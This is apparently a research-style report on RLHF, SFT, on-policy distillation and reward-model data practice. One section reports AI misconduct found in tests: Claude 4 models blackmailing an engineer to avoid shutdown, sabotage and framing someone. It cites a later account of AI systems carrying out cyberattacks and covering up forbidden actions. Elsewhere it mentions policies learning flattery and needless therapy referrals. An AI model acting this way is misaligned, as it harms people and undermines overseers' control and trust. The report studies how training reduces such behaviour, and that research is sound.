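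The rewards in these comparisons were mostly automatic checks, not human preferences. A check of a card-game answer has few flaws to exploit, but a policy trained on a reward model may learn habits such as flattery and apply them to unfamiliar prompts. The lessons about varied prompts and equal amounts of data should also apply to dialogue, since they concern SFT, but the size of reinforcement learning's advantage may differ there. Kirk and colleagues, who provide more direct evidence on preferences, found a smaller and less consistent advantage.

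### Why on-policy training forgets less

Fine-tuning on one task can damage unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models using SFT and GRPO with varied settings, to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. GRPO's reward depended only on whether the attempt succeeded, and they used no KL penalty.

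GRPO improved the language model on a new task and barely changed its scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, coding and instruction following. SFT reached similar performance on the new task but lowered those other scores, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. The best predictor averages over the original model's answers, whereas the usual RLHF penalty averages over those of the model being trained. A curve based on this predictor explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

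The example with right answers A and B shows why reinforcement learning can move a model less than behaviour cloning does. Many policies never give the wrong answer C. If training keeps only the right answers the original policy already gives, the trained policy gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the original policy, in the direction of the RLHF penalty, is ln(1 / 0.4) = 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. A perfect clone of demonstrators who always write B is also always right, but its divergence is ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 nats.

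Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy-gradient method ends at the perfect policy closest to the original. Real updates may favour A too much, for the reason given above. Even a policy that always answers A is only 1.20 nats from the original.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in pushing down wrong answers, which could be what protects old abilities. To test this, they trained on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

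| Objective | Source of the answers | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The policy | Yes | Low |
| Training on the policy's correct answers | The policy | No | Low |
| SFT | Outside the policy | No | High |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Outside the policy | Yes | High |

The source of the answers affected how much the model forgot. Two further experiments suggest that sampling from the policy is mainly a convenient way of staying close to it. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting.

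Hou and colleagues found in 2026 that solutions from a close relative of the model led to better generalisation than solutions from a stronger model. This fits the account above, though they didn't measure forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task harms performance on others, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

That result also doesn't guarantee that RLHF causes little forgetting. Training with a pass-or-fail reward stops changing a policy once its answers are always right. But a reward model can nearly always score some other answer higher, so the policy keeps changing unless a KL penalty or early stopping limits the change.

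### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines imitation with the policy's own samples. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. The grade for a token is

log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the grade is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.30. Training makes tokens with high grades more likely, without anyone having to judge whether the answer is good. The sum of an answer's grades, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so it is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly.

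The method therefore fills a gap between SFT and reinforcement learning:

| Aim of training | Answers from elsewhere | The policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match a demonstrator or teacher | BC and other SFT | On-policy distillation |
| Raise a reward or satisfy preferences | DPO on existing comparisons | PPO, RLOO, GRPO |

Like DAgger, it gives the student practice at continuing from its own mistakes. A human demonstrator can't directly replace the teacher, because people can't state a probability for every token. They could, however, rewrite the student's answers.

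If the benefits of reinforcement learning come from training on the policy's own samples, on-policy distillation should have the same benefits. The web agents that learned from a teacher's corrections to their failed sessions give some support to this, as do the policies that forgot little after training on their own correct answers. But training on a policy's own samples isn't always enough, since online DPO gained almost nothing in Swamy and colleagues' two-word task.

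Training a student on its own samples does not guarantee that it stays close to its starting point. On-policy distillation and SFT on unlimited teacher answers have the same perfect solution, a student identical to the teacher. If the teacher is very different from the original student, a student that matches it has changed equally under either method. On-policy distillation should protect old abilities best when the teacher is closely related to the student or training stops early.

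On-policy distillation is well suited to combining specialist models, the final step in DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each specialist can grade the student's answers in its own field, and if all the models share a starting point, the teachers are closely related to the student. The specialist grades every token, whereas a program's check gives one result for a whole answer. The student can become good at more fields than any one teacher, but imitation doesn't train it to surpass the best specialist in a field.

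### How far demonstrations of good conduct generalise

Developers also want a model to behave well in situations they didn't foresee. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes failed at this in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training was RLHF on ordinary chat, without the tools the model had in the tests. Preference training had therefore worked in conversation but had not carried over to settings where the model acted as an agent.

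They tried to fix this with SFT, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, using answers that Claude had written. Averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the results were:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
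| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the more explicit reasoning, the researchers added instructions about values to the prompt when Claude wrote its answers, then removed them before training. Claude wrote both versions of the data and never took the harmful option in either. The drop from 15% to 3% therefore came from the reasoning in the demonstrations, rather than from a reward or a change of author. Selecting the plain answers by preference-model score worked even worse than selecting them with a judge that only checked for the harmful action. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model could not reliably identify good behaviour in these situations.

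The advice data are better evidence of generalisation because in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The quality of these data was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without a matching improvement in the audit, so developers who relied on the tests could have thought they had solved the problem.

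Training on text without example answers also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Varied prompts helped reinforcement learning, as they had helped SFT on card games. Adding descriptions of tools to chat prompts made harmful actions fall faster, even though the task never required the tools.

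Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, and the experiments used its small and medium-sized models. The company has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which took no harmful action in these tests. In a later, less favourable assessment from inside the company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues show that some demonstrations generalise much further than others, but by Lindsey's account even the improved training leaves large gaps.

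## How the data are divided and collected

Anthropic's experiments on good conduct showed how much the choice of demonstrations can matter. Developers also have to decide which prompts to use at each stage, which comparisons to reserve for testing, how to divide the budget among kinds of data, and whose answers people compare. A poor choice can make a model worse or, in a way that is harder to notice, make it look better than it is.

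### Separate prompts for each stage

In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used non-overlapping sets of questions for behaviour cloning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They held out about 4% of the demonstrations to check the behaviour-cloned model.

Using the same questions for behaviour cloning and reward modelling could distort the comparisons. A clone that has trained on a question several times may partly reproduce the demonstrator's answer to it. Labellers comparing the clone's answers to that question would then see better and less varied answers than the clone would give to a new one. As a result, the reward model would train on too few examples of the clone's ordinary mistakes.

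Sharing questions between the reward model and reinforcement learning carries a different risk, because a reward model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Suppose labellers disagree with the majority on 16% of pairs, which would fit WebGPT's agreement rate. A reward model that had memorised its labels would rank the wrong answer higher in 16% of its training pairs. Reinforcement learning on the same questions would then push the policy towards some of those wrong answers. On new questions, the reward model relies on patterns learned from many labels, so single mistakes matter less.

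Not every developer uses separate prompts for preference model training and reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 of their reinforcement learning prompts from the preference model's training data. They added 369,000 prompts generated by a language model given about ten good examples, and found that the policy learned about equally fast from both sets. This is only weak evidence that reuse is harmless, since a policy could also raise its score by exploiting labels the preference model had memorised.

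*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the open models of that name, tested whether to reuse SFT prompts for DPO. The team compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT data with prompts from the same sources that SFT had not used. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, but the best mixture contained both kinds. Results for WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were inconsistent. In one mixture, unused WildChat prompts gave an average score of 61.8 and reused ones gave 61.3. In another, the reused prompts alone gave 62.3, and adding the unused ones lowered the score to 61.6.

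Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, never used a prompt for both SFT and preference training, because reuse had made results worse in their early trials. Using separate prompts for the two stages therefore seems a sensible default, but the gain in *Tulu 3* is too small to justify discarding good prompts when they are scarce. Both projects used DPO, so neither tested the risk of a reward model memorising labels.

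The number of different prompts matters more than the number of pairs formed from them. In *Tulu 3*, adding new prompts improved DPO's results, but going from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs on the same 64,000 prompts left the average score about the same and slightly lowered some scores. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open family of chat models, the company asked people to compare two answers instead of ranking several because this let it collect the widest variety of prompts.

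### Judges that took no part in training

Optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, so that model's scores exaggerate the improvement. A second reward model, trained on other comparisons, gives a fairer estimate because it doesn't have the same accidental errors.

Suppose two reward models measure true quality with two kinds of error, one shared by both models, such as a preference for long answers, and one particular to each. Assume that quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality has four times the variance of either error. If best-of-n raises the first model's score by 3 points, 2 points are real improvement, 0.5 comes from the shared error and 0.5 from the first model's own error. The second model's score would rise by 2.5 points, so measuring the gain with that model would remove only half of the exaggeration.

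WebGPT's validation reward model, which replaced human judges in the tests of data and model size, was a judge of this kind. Nakano and colleagues trusted it for best-of-n with up to 64 answers, but not for policies trained by reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that best-of-64 stays within about 3 nats of the clone, whereas reinforcement learning moved the largest policy about 12 nats away. At that distance, both reward models were trained on few relevant comparisons, and their shared errors matter more.

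Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons into two random halves and trained separate preference models on each. They then optimised policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against models trained on the first half, and scored the policies with models trained on the second. Each preference model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so they subtracted the model's average score on a fixed set of answers.

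The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the preference model that the policy was optimised against giving the higher average. Larger preference models were more robust. Small policies trained against equally small preference models eventually scored badly when evaluated with the 52-billion-parameter model.

The two scores diverge where the optimised score becomes inflated, but people's actual preference may keep rising well past that point. Agreement between the scores before then does not prove that people would agree with them, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and the same kinds of conversation. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

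They also had crowdworkers compare later policies from different stages of training, and the preference model had predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy, during training, wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had already shaped, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they compared. A good test therefore needs realistic conversations as well as an independent judge.

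Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a failure at Meta that checking a second reward model could have revealed. They trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase user engagement. They had one reward model trained on conversations with users and another trained on internal test conversations. The first scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the second did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial with users, version 12 barely changed how often people engaged with the characters, and those who did engage used them 2.9% less.

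The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. Reward models trained on different sources should share fewer errors than models trained on random halves of one dataset, so comparing them is a better check. But the 65% limit comes from a few releases of one product, and engagement isn't the same as quality.

### What counts as a separate example

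Splitting prompts at random can put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test data. If a business sent one template 200 times with different product names, and a random tenth of those prompts went into the test set, about 20 test prompts would each have about 180 near-copies in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a customer's prompts on the same side of the split. They also accepted at most 200 prompts per customer and removed duplicates by checking for prompts that shared a long opening.

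Comparisons that share a prompt need similar care. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because it had in effect trained on each answer up to eight times. They instead put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element and averaged the losses. For K ranked answers, the loss is

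L = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs of log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

Each prompt now contributes to one update, and the reward model processes each answer once, so nine answers take nine passes. Accuracy on unseen comparisons improved considerably. Lambert points out that averaging also gives every prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked answers would count six times as much as one with four.

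A test set is less informative if it contains pairs of responses to training prompts. If a reward model has learned in training that response A beats B and B beats C, correctly predicting that A beats C is little evidence that it can judge responses to new prompts.

Training and test data can also overlap when the same people label both. When Bai and colleagues chose which crowdworkers to keep working with, they found that about 20 had produced roughly 80% of their data. A random split of such data mostly tests whether a model can predict more choices by the same people. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this in a test that left out one group of labellers at a time. Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that most of what the reward models had learned applied to other labellers, at least to ones hired and instructed in the same way.

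Test labels also need to be less noisy than training labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of pairs, then compared reward models before and after training on them:

| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy where all three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only pairs with full agreement | 59.0% | 70.9% |
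| All three labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

When each test pair had only one label, training seemed to improve accuracy hardly at all. On test pairs with full agreement, accuracy improved by about 4 points, whichever training labels the team used. If a developer can collect only some repeated labels, they are therefore more useful in the test set. Pairs with full agreement are easier than average, so the 71% accuracy on them overstates accuracy on typical pairs. Nie and colleagues also warn that training on factual tasks may need more agreement than training on engagement.

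### Dividing a fixed budget

Labelling budgets are limited, so every demonstration leaves less money for comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this trade-off in more than 1,000 training runs. They trained models on 100 to 20,000 examples, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them for SFT and the rest for preference training. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

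With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, combining SFT and preference data was usually better, and the best share of preference data tended to grow with the budget. On every task except following instructions, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, even the best division was only modestly better than SFT alone.

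Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often answered with a word or phrase, while the training data contained step-by-step solutions in a fixed format. After preference training on 10,000 examples, the model showed more of its reasoning but still didn't follow the format reliably. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before preference training solved this and raised results on mathematics by 15% to 20%. Reducing the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model helped only slightly. On tasks that depended more on style, such as following instructions, results improved gradually as the share of SFT grew from zero.

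These budgets are measured in examples, which assumes that an SFT example and a preference example cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the mathematics data, an SFT answer cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011. From published prices for human work, they estimate a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1. They also simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the money on SFT was best only when the budget was small or an SFT answer was much cheaper than a preference judgement.

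WebGPT's division was similar to the best ones in this study, with demonstrations making up 22% of its examples and about 30% of its labelling hours. Meta used a much smaller share of demonstrations for Llama 2, about 2% of the total. It stopped at 27,540 demonstrations after examining 180 examples and finding that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those that people had written, and then collected about 1.4 million comparisons. *Llama 2* doesn't report how a different division would have performed.

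Applying the study by Raghavendra and colleagues to RLHF requires some care. They trained no reward models, and mainly used DPO to learn from preferences, with some runs using a related method, KTO. They used only language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They also trained each model on one task at a time, while a chatbot needs demonstrations of many kinds of request.

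Using a reward model could shift the best division toward comparisons or away from them. A large set of comparisons may be more useful than in DPO because a reward model can score any number of new answers, but a small set may be less useful. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The finding that some SFT should come first is the most likely to carry over, because reinforcement learning also depends on the policy already producing usable answers.

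### Why comparisons go out of date

As a policy improves, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training.

Part of the problem is a shortage of data on the new kinds of answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that even with unlimited data, a reward model's scores can depend on which answers people compared. This happens when a single scale can't describe people's preferences. In the earlier example, 60% of raters liked short answers and 40% liked long ones. If the data contain only comparisons with a medium answer, the short answer's fitted score is 0.61 higher than the long one's. If the same raters compare the short and long answers directly, the gap is 0.39.

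*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose. Ideally, its predictions don't depend on where the compared answers came from. With limited training data they do, because the model is less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

### Refreshing the comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels while reinforcement learning was running and retrained the reward model 19 times, at evenly spaced numbers of labels. Each time, they started again from the pretrained language model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. They scheduled 75% of the new labels for the first half of training, when the policy was changing fastest. Collecting labels during training was important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks such as writing in a positive style.

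The weekly updates to Anthropic's 2022 assistant lasted about five weeks. Bai and colleagues had started with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from the context-distilled model. They then added 52,000 from the same model using best-of-n selection, usually with n = 16, and 22,000 from models trained by RLHF. Because RLHF makes answers less varied, they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

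To test whether newer answers helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The preference model for one policy used only the first kind of data, while the preference model for the other used an equal mixture of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, and since both used the same amount of data, the benefit didn't come just from having more. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of best-of-n selection, which also supplied better answers. Bai and colleagues add that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better too.

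New comparisons also become harder to predict as answers improve. The final preference model was 74% accurate on the first kind of data, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

Even with frequent updates, comparison data can contain too few examples of good answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers continued each harmlessness conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data contained many replies to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies learned to suggest therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed this, and Bai and colleagues recommend asking people to choose the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

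Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches and kept 1,000 from each for testing. For every prompt, annotators compared answers from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures so that the answers would differ more. Up to version 3, Meta trained each version only on the best answers from the previous one, and version 3 became worse at writing rhyming poetry. Meta solved this problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

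Nie and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how comparisons age. In late 2024, they trained four reward models, each on all the data up to a certain month, and tested them on every batch. For annotators' judgements of replies in recorded conversations, the accuracies were:

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
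| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A model that was over 70% accurate on the batches it had trained on was usually 55% to 58% accurate on a new batch a month later. Adding the new batch to the training data restored its accuracy without harming its results on old batches. When annotators talked to the characters themselves, accuracy on later batches was mostly between 50% and 52%, close to guessing. The changing policy may not be the only cause, because the conversations and the product also changed over these months.

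Prompts for reinforcement learning also become outdated, because a prompt from the middle of a conversation includes the model's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a trial with users, the copy trained on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more use per engaged user than the other copy.

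None of these projects compared different intervals between updates while keeping the number of labels fixed. The evidence supports regular updates but doesn't show that weekly updates are better than monthly ones.

### Answers from other models

Developers using DPO often take the answers they compare from other models, which lets them reuse public data. *Tulu 3* used several models to answer each prompt and GPT-4o to rate the answers. Including answers from the SFT model that DPO would train gave better results than using only other models' answers. The choice of judge made little difference, with average scores between 56.6 and 57.3 across five judges.

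Other experiments mostly support using a policy's own answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) used artificial tasks and a reward model in place of human judges, and found that sampling more often from the current policy generally led to higher rewards. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on its own answers improved in 10 of 14 settings. When it was trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, its gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. *CroCo* attributes this to the source of the answers rather than their quality, but the smaller model's answers may also have been worse.

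When answers differ greatly in quality, their quality can matter more than whether they came from the model being trained. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a Mistral model with little previous post-training did better when trained on answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own. Llama and Gemma models that had already learned to follow instructions did better with their own answers. This may be because a weak model produces few good answers to learn from, while a capable one loses more from imitating unfamiliar text.

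*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), however, argues that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn as much from preference data without stronger models to write or judge the answers. It estimates that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or roughly 4 cents per prompt. One human comparison for each prompt would cost about $180,000 at the price of $0.67 per comparison that Raghavendra and colleagues cite. Model judgements are cheap enough to make labelling a policy's new answers after every round practical, but those labels contain the judge model's errors instead of people's.

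## How optimisation settings change the result

Two teams with the same demonstrations and comparisons can reach different conclusions about behaviour cloning (BC) and reward modelling because they have to choose settings at every stage of training. These include the number of passes over the data, the sampling temperature, the limit on how far the policy may move, and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. Nakano and colleagues found that the learning rate was generally the most important setting to tune in WebGPT. They set it to a tenth of the pretraining rate for BC and 0.4% of that rate for PPO.

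### Passes over the demonstrations

For each model size and stage, Nakano and colleagues stopped training at these points:

| Parameters | Passes of BC | Passes of reward modelling | Rounds of PPO | Divergence from BC after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 2 | 1 | 19 | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 5 | 1 | 30 | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 3 | 1 | 18 | About 12 nats |

Behaviour cloning ran for up to 12 passes over the demonstrations, and the stopping point was chosen by reward-model score. This score usually kept improving after the loss on held-out demonstrations had reached its minimum. The same happened in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning stage, where human ratings also rose.

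The loss and the reward model score can disagree because they apply to different texts. The loss depends on the probability the policy gives to the exact words a demonstrator wrote, while the reward model scores answers the policy wrote. Suppose that at one point in an answer, 90% of demonstrators use a good word and 10% use a weaker one. A policy that matches these rates has an average loss of 0.33 nats there. If further passes over the data raise the good word's probability to 99.5%, the average loss rises to 0.53, because the loss is very high whenever a demonstrator uses the weaker word. But the policy's own answers now contain the good word more often, which can raise their reward model score.

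Extra passes help in this way only if the wording they make more likely is good. In the *Self-Rewarding PPO* experiments, extra passes of SFT lowered benchmark scores instead. A developer can't tell from the loss alone which will happen, so someone has to judge answers sampled from the model.

Lowering the sampling temperature also favours the more probable word. At a temperature of 0.8, which Nakano and colleagues chose using human evaluations, the good word's share in the example rises from 90% to 94% without any more training. A model that has become very confident through repeated passes may therefore need a higher temperature than one that trained briefly. With best-of-n, a low temperature can improve a typical answer but leave the reward model fewer different answers to choose from.

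### The tuned baseline in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they first saw between BC and reinforcement learning by tuning the number of BC passes and the temperature, though they don't report how large the original gap was. After tuning, PPO still scored 0.32 higher than BC. If tuning had raised the BC model's score by 0.4 (an invented figure), comparing PPO with the untuned model would have more than doubled its apparent score advantage, to 0.72, and raised its win rate from 58% to 67%.

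A method's reported advantage can be partly due to a difference in tuning effort. It helps to know how many settings the researchers tried for each method, what measure they used to choose among them, and whether each policy had a suitable temperature. A comparison with a baseline left at default settings is especially weak evidence, because researchers have often spent months tuning the method they are proposing.

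WebGPT used the reward model to help choose when to stop training its behaviour-cloned model, as InstructGPT did for its SFT baseline. PPO and best-of-n are therefore compared against stronger baselines, which makes their remaining advantages more convincing.

### One pass and averaged weights for the reward model

Nakano and colleagues allowed up to six passes over the training data for the reward model, but stopped after one at every model size, based on accuracy on held-out comparisons. Extra passes also quickly made InstructGPT's reward model worse on unseen comparisons, although changing its learning rate by up to half made little difference.

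Reward models differ from BC here partly because each training example gives them less information. A demonstration provides a target at every token, while a comparison provides only one noisy choice between two long answers. On a second pass through the data, a reward model can start to memorise individual choices. Overfitting can help BC by making the policy's own writing more consistent, but a reward model doesn't generate text, so it gets no such benefit to offset the lost accuracy.

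Extra passes can also make the score differences too large. Doubling every difference has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL coefficient β, because that policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. The length of reward-model training could therefore change how strongly PPO optimises, even with β fixed. In practice the effect may be modest. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that PPO was quite robust to very different score ranges among its reward models.

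For both BC and reward modelling, Nakano and colleagues used a running average of the weights as the final model. After each training step, the software updates it as follows:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × current weights

Each training step uses a small batch, so the weights change partly in response to which examples are in it. Averaging the weights across steps cancels some of this noise. With a decay factor of 0.99, about half of the average comes from the latest 69 steps, and older weights gradually lose influence. Averaging needs memory for a second copy of the weights but no extra training.

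Nakano and colleagues did not measure how much averaging helped. Because of a bug, PPO and best-of-n used slightly different reward models at the two smaller sizes, unaveraged for PPO and averaged for best-of-n. The bug did not affect the 175-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't explain best-of-n's advantage there.

### How far PPO moved the policy

WebGPT's PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a clipping range of 0.2. In each round, which took several hours, the policy produced about 65,000 browsing commands and answers, and training used them once, in 128 small batches. Clipping affected about 1% to 2% of tokens, which Nakano and colleagues considered enough.

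The policy also wrote 15 extra answers from the references it had collected in each session. Answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward-model score than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. The extra answers made training about twice as sample-efficient.

At 12 nats, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 subtracts only 0.24 points of reward. Under the formula for the optimal policy, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another would eventually become e⁵⁰ times more likely relative to it than it was at the start. The penalty alone would therefore have let the policy move much further, so its movement was limited mainly by the decision to stop training.

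Best-of-64 changes the distribution of sessions by at most 3.17 nats, about a quarter of the PPO policy's 12 nats, yet it beat BC in more comparisons than PPO did. One reason is that divergence includes every change in probability, whether or not the change improves the answer. Suppose a session contains ten choices between two equally good wordings, each with a probability of 50%. If PPO happens to settle on one wording each time, the divergence rises by 6.9 nats and quality stays the same. Best-of-64 changes a session's probability only according to how its score ranks, so choices that don't affect the ranking add nothing to its divergence.

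A divergence limit that works for one method may not suit another. PPO's gain could have been even smaller at 3 nats, so it doesn't follow that PPO should have stopped there. Limits also don't transfer easily between tasks, because divergence adds up over every token and a browsing session contains many more tokens than a short reply.

### The KL coefficient and early stopping

Developers can limit divergence by raising the KL coefficient or stopping training earlier. Testing several coefficients properly takes a separate run for each. But a single run with a low coefficient passes through many levels of divergence, so developers can save the policy along the way and compare the saved versions.

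Nakano and colleagues relied partly on stopping training at a divergence limit. With their large batches, divergence grew slowly at first, and the KL penalty coefficient made less difference until training approached convergence. For the largest model, they had people compare results at a couple of divergence limits, then used those comparisons to set limits for the smaller models. Gao and colleagues later found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, which supports this approach.

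Early stopping needs a good measure of quality other than the score being optimised. A stopping point applies only to a particular learning rate and batch size, because a faster run reaches the same divergence in fewer rounds.

Some KL penalty is useful. InstructGPT's PPO runs used a coefficient of 0.02, and in the project's tests, human ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

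Many reinforcement learning systems add an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable actions to keep the policy exploring. Nakano and colleagues left it out because it is equivalent to a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards giving every token the same probability. That target is arbitrary, since splitting one token into two identical ones would change it. The BC model is a more sensible reference for the KL penalty.

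### Details that can make PPO fail

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts and described more than 20 details of the procedure. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using the same learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO.

Software fills short answers with padding tokens so that every answer in a batch has the same length, and training ignores these tokens. Programmers commonly use the model's end-of-text token as padding. Training then also ignores the end-of-text token that marks the real end of each answer, so the model doesn't learn to stop.

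The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end token, so Huang and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that reached the length limit without producing one. A fixed penalty works only if complete answers usually score higher, so it helped that they had shifted the scores to make human-written summaries average zero. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a penalty of −10 for cut-off answers.

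They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the probability ratio that PPO clips differs from 1 even before any weight changes.

GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs moved about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model and won less than 20% of the time. Some of their summaries ran all the words together. Huang and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05, which subtracted 4.25 points of reward at 85 nats, but both runs still had higher rewards after the penalty than the more successful ones.

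Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment with four random seeds and found that the same settings sometimes worked and sometimes failed, so a comparison based on a single run could have given either result. The small reward model probably also contributed to the failures. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77%. A poor reward model may need a higher KL coefficient than a good one.

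In another test, rescaling the rewards within each batch lowered the win rate but also made summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without rescaling did about equally well, which shows how length can distort the apparent effect of a setting.

### PPO and DPO with the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two methods on five preference datasets, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model each time. The researchers used the same comparisons for both methods and tuned both in trial runs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average over 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

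Other changes had effects of similar or greater size:

| Change | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| PPO instead of DPO | +0.7 |
| PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | +0.6 |
| PPO with batches eight times larger | −0.6 |
| DPO on the best of 14 datasets instead of the worst | +9.5 |

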